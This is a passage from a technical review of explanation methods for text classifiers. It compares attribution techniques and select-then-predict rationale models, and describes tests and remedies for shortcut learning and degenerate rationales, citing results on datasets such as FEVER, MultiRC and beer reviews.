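When the evidence is in one place, as in FEVER, a model can answer from a single sentence with no measurable loss of accuracy, and it can learn to do so without training data that marks the evidence. If accuracy drops by several points on such a task, the selector is probably the cause, and it is worth trying another selector design before letting the predictor read the full text. When documents are too long for the predictor, a good selector may even improve accuracy.

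When the evidence is spread over several sentences, as in MultiRC, the court cases and the overdose reports, the loss is typically between zero and six points. The near-zero losses on MultiRC may be misleading, because the full-text model fails to use some of the information in the passage. BERT scored about 67 with the whole passage but 76.6 with all the human-marked sentences. A stronger model that combined the sentences properly would score higher than one that answers from a single sentence, however well chosen. For such tasks, the predictor should receive several sentences and process them together.

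Texts with evidence on both sides are the hardest case. A single sentence is enough only if the selector has been trained on marked examples to recognize a verdict, and even then the model lost 4.5 points on film reviews. Longer selections reduce the need for marked examples but make the explanation less useful. Paranjape and colleagues limited each review to 36 sentences, and 40% of that is about 14. A reader given 14 sentences of praise and complaint knows what text the predictor received, but still has to guess which sentences decided the label.

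## Tests of post-hoc attribution on text models

Post-hoc attribution does not reduce a model's accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged. It requires no retraining or marked evidence. Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, but LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, so a user can get word scores from almost any classifier already in use.

Different methods can give very different scores for the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence from a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from the length of the gradient, a middling score from integrated gradients, and the lowest from input times gradient and from LIME. A developer couldn't tell from these scores whether the model judges films by the names in the review.

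Researchers have tested which attribution scores to trust by randomizing the model's weights, planting a known reason for the prediction, and deleting the highest-scoring words.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation that reflects what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the explanations before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, and compared the resulting explanations with those for networks trained on the true labels.

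Simple gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture when all the weights were random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without training. With integrated gradients and input times gradient, the signs of the scores were soon scrambled, but the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, so a person looking only at the picture could have missed the change.

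In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that such results depend on the images. If a photo contains one object in the centre, a good explanation highlights that object, and an untrained network may respond to it too. They therefore placed two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Guided BackProp then highlighted the relevant photo for the trained network and both photos for the untrained one. They still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

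In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) adapted the test to text. They used four datasets, from news headlines to biographies, and four transformers from the BERT family. For each text, they listed the 25% of words that scored highest under each of two models, then divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and transformer.

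| Method | Two trained models | A trained model and a partly scrambled one |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only SHAP gives clearly different scores for the scrambled model and a trained one. Zafar and colleagues scrambled only the final layers, which turn the transformer's output into a label, and left the transformer itself unchanged. Since the gradients pass through all of the transformer's layers, their similar scores may reflect what those layers learned rather than a flaw in the gradient methods. The result does show that the length of the gradient depends very little on the final layers.

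The two trained models in the table differ only in the random starting values of their final layers, and they give the same label to the vast majority of texts. Zafar and colleagues therefore expect the same explanations from both and count differences as a failure. That seems too strict, because if a review calls a film "wonderful", "moving" and "superb", two models can reach the same label from different words, and accurate explanations would then differ. Zafar and colleagues mention such redundancy as a possible cause of the differences. It is still awkward for users that retraining a model can change its explanations without changing its answers.

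### Scoring whole sentences

Attribution methods can score sentences as well as words. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compared the two with SHAP on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, again with four transformers. To score sentences, SHAP deletes whole sentences instead of single words. The overlap between two trained models was higher for sentences than for words in 8 of the 12 combinations of dataset and transformer, and the four exceptions were all on the Wikipedia articles. The overlap with a scrambled model was lower for sentences in 10 of the 12. With integrated gradients, sentences mostly did better than words when two trained models were compared, but worse when a trained model was compared with a scrambled one.

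For BERT on film reviews, the two trained models had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases, but never the same top quarter of words. This is partly because a review has far fewer sentences than words. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is one of 28 possible pairs, so two random choices would match about 4% of the time. Two random choices of 50 words from 200 would almost never match. The 53% is far above chance, but the comparison with words exaggerates the advantage of sentences.

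Sentence scores also change less than word scores when a user runs SHAP again on the same text. SHAP estimates its scores from a sample of altered copies, which varies from run to run. Zafar and colleagues used 2,048 copies plus two for each unit scored. This is enough to cover all 256 combinations of eight sentences, but only a tiny fraction of the combinations of 200 words. Over ten runs, the median overlap between the top-ranked sentences was 12 to 67 points higher than between the top-ranked words. Sentence scores made by adding up word scores didn't have this benefit and were often less stable than the word scores themselves. Deleting whole sentences is therefore a better way to get sentence scores from SHAP.

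### Planting a known shortcut

Stable scores can still be wrong, and it is hard to check them without knowing what the model relied on. Bastings and colleagues solved this problem by planting the reason themselves. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not, and invented tokens that occur in none of them. They then planted three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token determines the label: one marker for the first label and another for the second.
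- A marker determines the label only if a further special token is also in the text.
- Both markers are in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

To create the training examples, they copied existing texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. Adding these examples made each training set 20% larger. Models trained on the enlarged sets were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that followed the rule, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on them. Nothing else in these texts predicted the label, so the models trained on the enlarged sets must have used the planted tokens.

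A faithful method should rank these planted tokens at the top. The table gives the share of the top one or two places that went to planted tokens, with the lowest and highest results across the datasets. For integrated gradients, it shows results for the baseline with the highest average on each network. An LSTM is a recurrent network, an older type of model.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
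|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The length of the gradient, the simplest of these scores, identified the planted tokens almost perfectly in BERT, but in the LSTM it typically identified only one token of a pair. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. A method that works on one kind of network may fail on another, and a method that finds single tokens may not find both tokens of a pair.

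Small technical choices also had large effects. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced the score to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel out. For the single token in long film reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.99 with BERT's mask token as the baseline but only 0.28 with its padding token. The method satisfies completeness with either baseline, so developers can't use completeness to choose between them.

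These tests are probably easier than real debugging, because a planted token fully determines the label, while a natural shortcut usually competes with other evidence. Bastings and colleagues cite the example of BERT models that largely ignore a film review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". They trained each model only once and warn that results may differ for larger networks.

An attribution method can score perfectly and still not show the whole reason for a prediction. For example, when the order of two markers determines the label, an ideal method highlights both markers for either label. The developer learns which tokens matter but has to work out the ordering rule from many examples.

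### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Deletion tests don't need planted tokens, so researchers can run them on ordinary texts. ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency are tests of this kind. Zafar, Donini and colleagues used a simpler version, deleting words in order of their scores until the model's predicted label changed. For BERT on film reviews, they had to delete 58% of the words on average when the order was random, 46% with gradient length, 39% with integrated gradients and 10% with SHAP.

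Gradient length, which found planted tokens in BERT almost perfectly, is therefore the weakest of the three methods here. One likely reason is that a length is never negative. In a favourable review with some complaints, gradient length may give the complaints high scores because they affect the output, but deleting them makes the model more confident that the review is favourable. SHAP gives such words negative scores, so the program deletes them last. SHAP also computes its scores by deleting words, which gives it an advantage in a test that also deletes words.

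Other deletion studies haven't settled which method is best. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues report that *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) found that gradient-based methods did best. Bastings and colleagues complain that evaluations based on different assumptions have led to conflicting recommendations.

The standing objection to all these tests is that the damaged text is unlike the training data, so a drop in probability may show only that the model handles broken sentences badly. Zafar, Donini and colleagues point out that attribution methods that delete words to compute their scores have the same problem.

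One reply is to delete the highest-scoring words from both the training and test data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model has then been trained on texts with similar gaps. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) applied this method to LSTMs, deleting words in rounds. They found that the quality of the scores depended on the task, as Bastings and colleagues report.

Retraining also has a drawback, because the scores explain the original model rather than the retrained one. After "Crawford married four times" is deleted, the retrained model can learn to use the sentence about her divorces instead, so accuracy may not fall even if the original model relied on the deleted sentence. Deleting in rounds reduces this problem, since a later round can remove the substitute.

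Another reply is to compare each method with random deletion of the same amount of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, recommend trusting a method on new kinds of text only if it scores above this baseline. The comparison corrects only partly for the effect of missing words, because a gap in place of "wonderful" may disrupt the model's prediction more than a gap in place of "the", even if the model didn't rely on "wonderful".

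Zafar, Donini and colleagues propose a further baseline, a partly scrambled model whose final layers are random. Every method they tested beat random deletion on this model too, and for BERT on single sentences from film reviews, SHAP needed to delete only about half as many words as random deletion did. They consider this a failure, but it may be the right result, because the scrambled model still computes its label from the words and a faithful method should find the words that influence it. The finding is better read as a warning that a good deletion score doesn't show that the model has learned anything sensible.

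Deleting whole sentences should weaken the objection, because the remaining sentences are still grammatical. But a review without its verdict can still be unusual, and a later pronoun may lose its referent.

### Both kinds of explanation on unfamiliar text

Most tests use new texts from the same source as the training data, but people also apply models to texts from other sources, where they may need explanations most. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested both attribution and select-then-predict models on such texts. They used two groups of three datasets: film and business reviews (SST, IMDB and Yelp), and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on all three in its group, giving 6 training-test pairs from the same dataset and 12 from different datasets.

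For attribution, they trained BERT-base on full texts and compared five methods with random scores: attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a neutral input. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight, so a large weight counts for little if changing it would hardly affect the prediction.

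Their versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency run from 0 to 1 and are adjusted for the model's output on a blank input. Higher is better for both. Each score is an average over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The table shows comprehensiveness for some of the combinations.

| Trained on → tested on | Random | Attention | DeepLift | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
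|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Yelp → SST | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Instruments → instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Instruments → pantry | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text, but faithfulness scores often rose. DeepLift's score went from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The score of a random baseline rose by the same amounts, so DeepLift's lead stayed at 0.04. The model had become easier to disturb, while DeepLift was no better at finding the words the model relied on. For the model trained on instrument reviews and tested on pantry reviews, attention and DeepLift did worse than the random baseline.

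Scaled attention had the highest score on both measures in all 18 combinations, although its lead was sometimes small. This is surprising given the case against attention weights. Multiplying the weights by the slope evidently helps a great deal. It is hard to say whether scaled attention is better than gradient length, which did best for BERT in the planted-shortcut tests, because neither study included the other's best method.

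Chrysostomou and Aletras treat select-then-predict models as faithful by design, so they measured only the models' accuracy. They tested HardKuma, an LSTM that learns to select words through a smooth substitute for random sampling, and FRESH, which they used with BERT. Both select words rather than sentences. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs, for some unfamiliar combinations. The FRESH results use scaled attention.

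| Trained on → tested on | Full-text LSTM | HardKuma | Full-text BERT | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Pantry → instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| Instruments → pantry | 61.1 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 64.5 |

HardKuma did not differ significantly from its full-text model in 9 of the 12 unfamiliar combinations. The same was true of FRESH in 5 of the 12 with scaled attention or DeepLift, and in none with the other three attribution methods. These counts don't show that HardKuma is the better model, because its full-text model is a weaker network than FRESH's. With the better of its two best attribution methods, FRESH had a higher F1 than HardKuma in 16 of all 18 combinations. With only five runs per model, a significance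 test can also miss a difference of several points, so a non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally accurate.

The worst losses came after training on Yelp. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that HardKuma learned patterns specific to that very large dataset. It selected 57% of the words in an SST sentence after training on SST but only 14% after training on Yelp. FRESH kept 20% of each short SST sentence after training on excerpts from much longer reviews. Their examples also show that the training data affects which words a model focuses on. For the review "Delicious and at a good price. Would recommend", the model trained on pantry goods focused on "delicious", while models trained on music products focused on "good" and "would recommend".

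FRESH links the two kinds of explanation by using attribution scores to select its excerpts. Chrysostomou and Aletras found no consistent relationship between an attribution method's deletion scores and the usefulness of its excerpts. The correlation between sufficiency and FRESH's accuracy ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, but each correlation was calculated from only five methods, so it has to reach about 0.9 to be significant. Scaled attention was the best method by deletion and also gave FRESH its highest accuracy in most combinations.

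### Training a model to suit its explanations

In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) tried to raise faithfulness scores by changing the model. Their training method, REGEX, makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input and pushes its attention weights towards the scores from integrated gradients. Training takes 2.1 times as long, and accuracy stays about the same. On IMDB, scaled attention improved on the deletion test, with its sufficiency rising from 0.55 to 0.82, while the sufficiency of random scores barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.34.

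REGEX raised the sufficiency of scaled attention on the pantry reviews from 0.46 to 0.79, but it also raised that of random scores from 0.25 to 0.55, so most of the gain came from a model that handles missing words better. The overlap between the top-scoring words of separately trained models also rose, from 33–44% to 41–56%. However, REGEX can't explain an already trained model, so it lacks one of the main advantages of post-hoc attribution.

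### Extracts from a finished model

Attribution scores often pick out scattered words, while a select-then-predict model can return a passage. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) use an ordinary classifier to extract passages. Their method, MaRC, is related to their self-training model, but it leaves the classifier unchanged and searches for a separate mask for each text.

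MaRC builds the same "kept" and "removed" versions of the text as the self-training model, and adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

−L(kept) + L(removed) + size penalty + narrowness penalty

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label. The first two terms reward a mask that keeps enough evidence for the label and leaves little of it outside. The size penalty limits how much text the mask keeps, and the narrowness penalty favours passages over isolated words.

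To produce passages, MaRC lets each word influence its neighbours. Word i has a weight wᵢ and a width sᵢ, and the mask value of word j is

λⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−(i − j)² / sᵢ))

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose one word has a weight of 4 and a width of 4, and all other weights are zero. Its own mask value is 0.98, and the values of the next three words are 0.96, 0.81 and 0.60. With a width of 0.5, the value of the next word would be only 0.63. The program can still choose a small width where a sharp boundary improves the result.

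Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with BERT-base. Token F1 measures the overlap between the predicted words and the words that people marked. Passage F1 counts a marked passage as found if the words it shares with a predicted passage make up more than half of the two passages combined. Lower sufficiency is better, as in ERASER. For gradient length and integrated gradients, the table shows the variant with the better deletion scores.

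| Method | Token F1 | Passage F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Deleting one part at a time | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Gradient length | 0.435 | 0.040 | 0.132 | 0.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

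MaRC agreed best with the human marks, but with a passage F1 of 0.163 it still missed or misplaced most passages. Shapley sampling did much better on comprehensiveness, which Brinner and Zarrieß attribute to how closely the method resembles the deletion test. Their results suggest that an explanation can highlight readable passages and still capture much of what influences the model.

The objection to damaged text also applies to MaRC. A vector that is 60% "wonderful" and 40% filler corresponds to no real word, and a search over such inputs may find masks that exploit the classifier's odd behavior on them. Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise during the search to make this less likely. The extract also lacks the guarantee that a select-then-predict model provides.

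The search requires hundreds of passes through the network and takes two to three minutes per text for BERT-base. A developer could examine about 200 predictions with it overnight, but it is too slow for most applications that need an explanation with each prediction.

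## Tests of whether selected text reveals the model's reasons

Experiments on select-then-predict models examine why the selector chose particular text and what in that text determined the label, since the design doesn't guarantee an answer to either question. Most alter the text slightly and record what happens to the selection.

### Replacing one word

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the rationale changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. They used two models that select words, HardKuma and one by Lei and colleagues. The texts were single sentences from film reviews (SST), labelled on a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. HardKuma was 47.3% accurate and selected 24.9% of the words. Lei and colleagues' model was 43.3% accurate and selected 23.1%.

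A program replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time. It hid the word, used BERT to generate 30 candidates for the gap, and chose the highest-ranked candidate that a dictionary of synonyms also listed. In "A pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking", for example, "piece" became "slice". Five graduate students checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged and that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91.

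The results cover only replacements that left the model's label unchanged.

| | HardKuma | Lei and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Replacements that changed it by exactly one word | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Share of all changes that occurred at the replaced word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

In Lei and colleagues' model, most changes to the rationale added or removed the replaced word itself. In HardKuma, the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected other words, often five or more words away. The changes were also spread over many sentences, so a few unusual sentences could not account for them.

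Zheng and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to predict such changes. They showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten sentences with the model's rationales before and after a replacement. Each student then answered 20 questions, choosing which of two pairs of rationales was the model's own. They got 45 of 80 answers right, compared with 40 expected from guessing. With so few answers, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 67%. This rules out a good understanding of the selector but not a slight one, and the students had only ten examples to learn from.

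These figures can't be applied directly to sentence selection. An SST text has only one sentence, so a sentence-level selector would have nothing to choose between. In a longer document, replacing a word in a way that adds or drops one word of a word-level rationale would usually leave the selected sentence the same, because the selection changes only if a different sentence scores highest. That could easily happen in the Crawford extract, where two sentences support the claim about equally well, but the newly selected sentence would be just as good as evidence. In Glockner and colleagues' model, replacing a word in one sentence can't affect another sentence's score. Still, a sentence-level selector that processes the whole document could be as hard to predict as HardKuma, and readers couldn't tell this from its rationales.

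### Using selected sentences to find shortcuts

When a model answers from one sentence, that sentence is a clue to how the model works. Glockner and colleagues used such sentences to investigate MultiRC. Every question in that dataset needs at least two sentences to answer, but their single-sentence model did about as well as BERT did with the full text.

They first compared the selected sentences with those people had marked as evidence. Among the answers it classified correctly, the best model trained only on labels selected a marked sentence for 79.4% of the true ones but only 36.2% of the false ones. It seemed to search for support for the proposed answer and output False if it found none. Training with the marked evidence raised the figure for false answers to 80.3% but hardly improved its accuracy.

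Full-text BERT behaved similarly. When Glockner and colleagues deleted all the marked evidence from the passages and reran their best full-text model, it still classified 81.8% of the false answers correctly, but only 28.4% of the true ones. The model therefore labels answers false almost by default, and a sentence shown alongside that label may have had little to do with the decision.

The selected sentences also show what the models treat as support. For True predictions, these sentences tend to share many words with the proposed answer. One question is where Jenny and her friends fell asleep, with the proposed answer "in the water". The model trained only on labels selected "They changed into their bathing suits and went to the water" and wrongly output True. A user can see that this sentence doesn't answer the question and that the word "water" probably caused the mistake. The model trained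 with marked evidence selected a sentence saying that they fell asleep after several hours, and correctly output False.

To find out how far word overlap alone can go, Glockner and colleagues gave each sentence the score

r = 0.4 × (words shared with the question) + 1.0 × (words shared with the answer)

and trained a logistic regression on the two word counts of the highest-scoring sentence. This model has no access to word order or meaning, yet its macro F1 was 58.1, against 67.3 for full-text BERT and 36.3 for always answering False.

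They then grouped the test items by how many of three single-sentence models had answered them correctly, and calculated full-text BERT's score for each group. For this analysis they replaced the failed training run with the later, successful one.

| Single-sentence models that were right | Items | Full-text BERT, F1 | Word-overlap model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 93.3 | 69.7 |
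| Two | 1,114 | 65.7 | 45.2 |
| One | 779 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| None | 641 | 11.8 | 28.8 |

We should expect some difference between the groups, because the same items are hard for similar networks trained on the same data. But if the items in the last group were merely hard, BERT would have to guess and score about 50. Its score of 11.8 means that it nearly always gave the same wrong answer as models that predicted from one sentence, even though it had the whole passage. This is strong evidence that BERT relied on the same shortcuts and rarely combined sentences.

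The same kind of analysis supports Glockner and colleagues' doubts about training with marked evidence. They looked at cases where their two-sentence variant trained with marked evidence selected the same sentence as the version trained without it, plus one more. When the prediction was True, the shared sentence alone led to the same label in 96.8% of cases, and the additional sentence alone in only 51.3%. The model evidently didn't need many of these additional sentences. For False predictions, the additional sentence mattered more. It alone led to the same label in 99.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% for the shared one.

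### When the claim gives the answer away

On FEVER, the shortcut can be in the claim, which the predictor always receives. Some phrases occur mostly in false claims, so a model can often guess the label from the claim's wording. Glockner and colleagues tested their models on 717 cases from a "symmetric" version of FEVER. The designers of that version added new claims and evidence to existing ones so that these phrases no longer indicate the label.

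| Model | Symmetric FEVER, F1 |
|---|---|
| Full-text BERT | 64.5 ± 1.5 |
| One sentence, labels only | 65.1 ± 0.2 |
| One sentence, with marked evidence | 67.8 ± 3.7 |

All three models scored more than 20 points lower than on standard FEVER. Marked evidence may have helped a little, but the difference in scores is smaller than the variation between training runs. Predicting from one sentence did not prevent this drop, because it restricts only what the model uses from the document.

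The query-only candidate should have exposed this problem, but the model trained only on labels rarely selected it. A user would usually have seen a relevant sentence next to a label that depended heavily on the wording of the claim. The scores could have warned the user, because this model scored many unselected sentences almost as high as the selected ones, which suggests that the selected sentence was often not essential. An interface could also display the label that the model computes from the claim alone. If that label is the same and the confidence is nearly the same, the sentence probably contributed little.

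### How training together can go wrong

The shortcuts in MultiRC and FEVER come from the data, but a selector and a predictor that learn together can also develop their own. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses the term degeneration for rationales that merely encode the label, like the full stops and commas in Pruthi and colleagues' example. The paper includes a review of a cloudy, washed-out beer that "looks pretty gross". Lei and colleagues' model and a variant whose selector also received a predicted label both left out "pretty gross". The original model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no", and the variant selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

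*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen even if the data contain no misleading patterns. Suppose that 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector happens to pass on a full stop from 600 of the positive reviews and 400 of the negative ones. Among the rationales with a full stop, 60% now come from positive reviews, so the predictor learns to associate full stops with positive reviews. This rewards the selector for passing on full stops from positive reviews, and the next round of training strengthens the association. In symbols, a pattern T can be independent of the label Y in the data, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y). But the predictor learns from P(Y | T, g), where g is the selector, and this can differ from P(Y).

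Liu and colleagues had a selector keep a random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so the fragments seem to contain little real information about the label.

This experiment leaves unclear how much information the fragments contain. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it must have memorised a good part of the training fragments. The second predictor had never been trained on fragments, so its 58% may understate what they contain. The experiment does show that high training accuracy is no sign of a sensible rationale. Another of Liu and colleagues' results suggests the same about test accuracy. On hotel reviews labelled for service, Lei and colleagues' model was 97.5% accurate, but the F1 between its rationales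 and the words people marked was only 33.5.

### Remedies for degenerate and spurious selection

Yu and colleagues' remedy is a second predictor, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the discarded text. Let L_p be the loss of the main predictor and L_c the loss of the complement predictor. The selector's loss includes the term

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where h is the margin by which the rationale should be more informative than the rest. Suppose h is 0.5. If the selector passes on only a full stop as a code, L_p may be 0.1, but L_c may also be 0.1, because all the real evidence is still in the discarded text. The penalty is then 0.5. If the selector passes on the real evidence, L_c may rise to 0.7, about the loss of a coin toss, and the penalty is zero.

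Yu and colleagues prove that the best solution to their training problem is a rationale that is short, sufficient for the label and clearly more informative than the text it leaves out. They report that adding the complement predictor to Lei and colleagues' model improves both its accuracy and its rationales, and that accuracy improves further when the selector receives the label predicted by a full-text classifier. They acknowledge that such a selector would make degeneration worse without the complement predictor.

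Zheng and colleagues object that the selector can meet the objectives for both predictors by passing on the real evidence with a code added to it. The main predictor could then use only the code, and the rationale would look more convincing than before. The remedy also penalises good selections when the evidence is redundant. If the selector is allowed to keep only one of the two sentences about Crawford's marriages, the complement predictor can still find the answer in the other.

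A different problem arises when a feature really does correlate with the label but isn't a reason for it, like the word "horror" in film reviews. This is called a spurious correlation. The complement predictor can't solve this, because it treats any informative text as worth selecting. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, assume that the developer has data from several environments, such as different review websites, and that only real reasons have the same relationship with the label in all of them. The rationale Z should then satisfy

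H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the label Y and E is the environment. In words, once the rationale is known, learning which website the review came from shouldn't help to predict the label.

Suppose two websites have equally many reviews with the word "horror", and 80% of these are negative on one site and 40% on the other. Overall, 60% are negative, so the uncertainty about whether such a review is negative is 0.97 bits. Knowing the website reduces this to 0.85 bits on average, so "horror" fails the test. If 90% of the reviews with "lacks cohesion" are negative on both sites, knowing the website doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the phrase passes.

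*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies invariant rationalization to toxic comments. During training, one predictor receives only the rationale and another also receives the environment, while the selector learns to keep the gap between their losses small. The method depends on suitable environments. If horror films got equally poor ratings on both websites, it would have no basis for rejecting the word. Liu and colleagues add that methods aimed at correlations in the data don't address correlations that the selector creates.

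Their own remedy trains an attacker alongside the model. The attacker selects text that leads the predictor to the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, for example, the attacker will pick full stops from negative reviews. The predictor must then learn to give each label a probability of 50% for whatever the attacker selects. It can still learn from real evidence. A word of praise gets a target of 100% positive when the selector picks it from a positive review and 50% when the attacker picks it from a negative one. If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the average target is at least 75% positive.

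The attacker improved the overlap with human marks in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points. On hotel service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy stayed almost the same at 97.0%. Each result comes from a single random starting point. In ordinary models, the attacker changed the label in a large share of cases, which Liu and colleagues take as proof that the predictors had learned meaningless patterns. But many reviews contain both praise and complaints, so an attacker could also change the label by selecting a real complaint from a positive review.

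The remedies described so far were developed for models that select words, but Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, work with models that select one sentence. A typical training text is "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic", with a positive label for smell. Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so the model may learn to judge smell from the sentence about taste. Plyler and Chi replace the selected sentence with one that the model selected from a review with the opposite label, and reverse the label of the new text. If the selector chose correctly, the result might be "It smells terrible. It tastes fantastic", with a negative label. In this text, taste no longer indicates smell. They train a new selector on the original and altered reviews, use it to make better replacements, and repeat this up to five times.

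The table shows the percentage of selected sentences that were about the right aspect according to human annotators, averaged over three runs. Palatability is how the beer feels in the mouth.

| Aspect | Labels only | With complement predictor | One round of replacements | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 47.5 ± 21.3 | 56.4 ± 11.3 | 62.9 ± 23.1 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| Beer: smell | 56.0 ± 10.8 | 50.8 ± 4.0 | 77.8 ± 11.9 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
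| Beer: palatability | 23.1 ± 3.9 | 30.9 ± 5.9 | 24.7 ± 5.4 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
| Hotel: location | 71.0 ± 4.1 | 60.3 ± 6.9 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| Hotel: service | 66.8 ± 4.3 | 64.7 ± 4.0 | 70.0 ± 5.4 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 55.8 ± 2.7 | 50.5 ± 7.2 | 53.9 ± 15.7 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |

The first column shows that selecting whole sentences doesn't prevent spurious selection. When trained only on labels, the model chose a sentence about the wrong aspect in 29% to 77% of reviews. But a reader can easily notice this mistake, because a sentence about taste is not a reason for a verdict on smell. If the model had selected only the word "great" from that sentence, the reader couldn't tell that it referred to taste.

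The complement predictor helped on only two of the six aspects, though Plyler and Chi tested it without the selector that receives a predicted label. Repeated replacement had the highest average on all six, but some of its results varied widely between runs. This fits their proof, for a simplified case, that repeated replacement converges on the right aspect if the first selector's error rate is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, each round makes the selector worse. A developer without human marks would have to read a sample of the selected sentences to find out whether the selector had converged on the right aspect or become worse.

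### Inserting a misleading sentence

A selector that discards irrelevant text should also protect the predictor from text added to mislead it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by inserting one sentence into each test document. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the article about Lopez. The correct label is still SUPPORTS, but the new sentence resembles the claim and seems to contradict it. In weaker versions, they inserted random words or an arbitrary sentence from Wikipedia.

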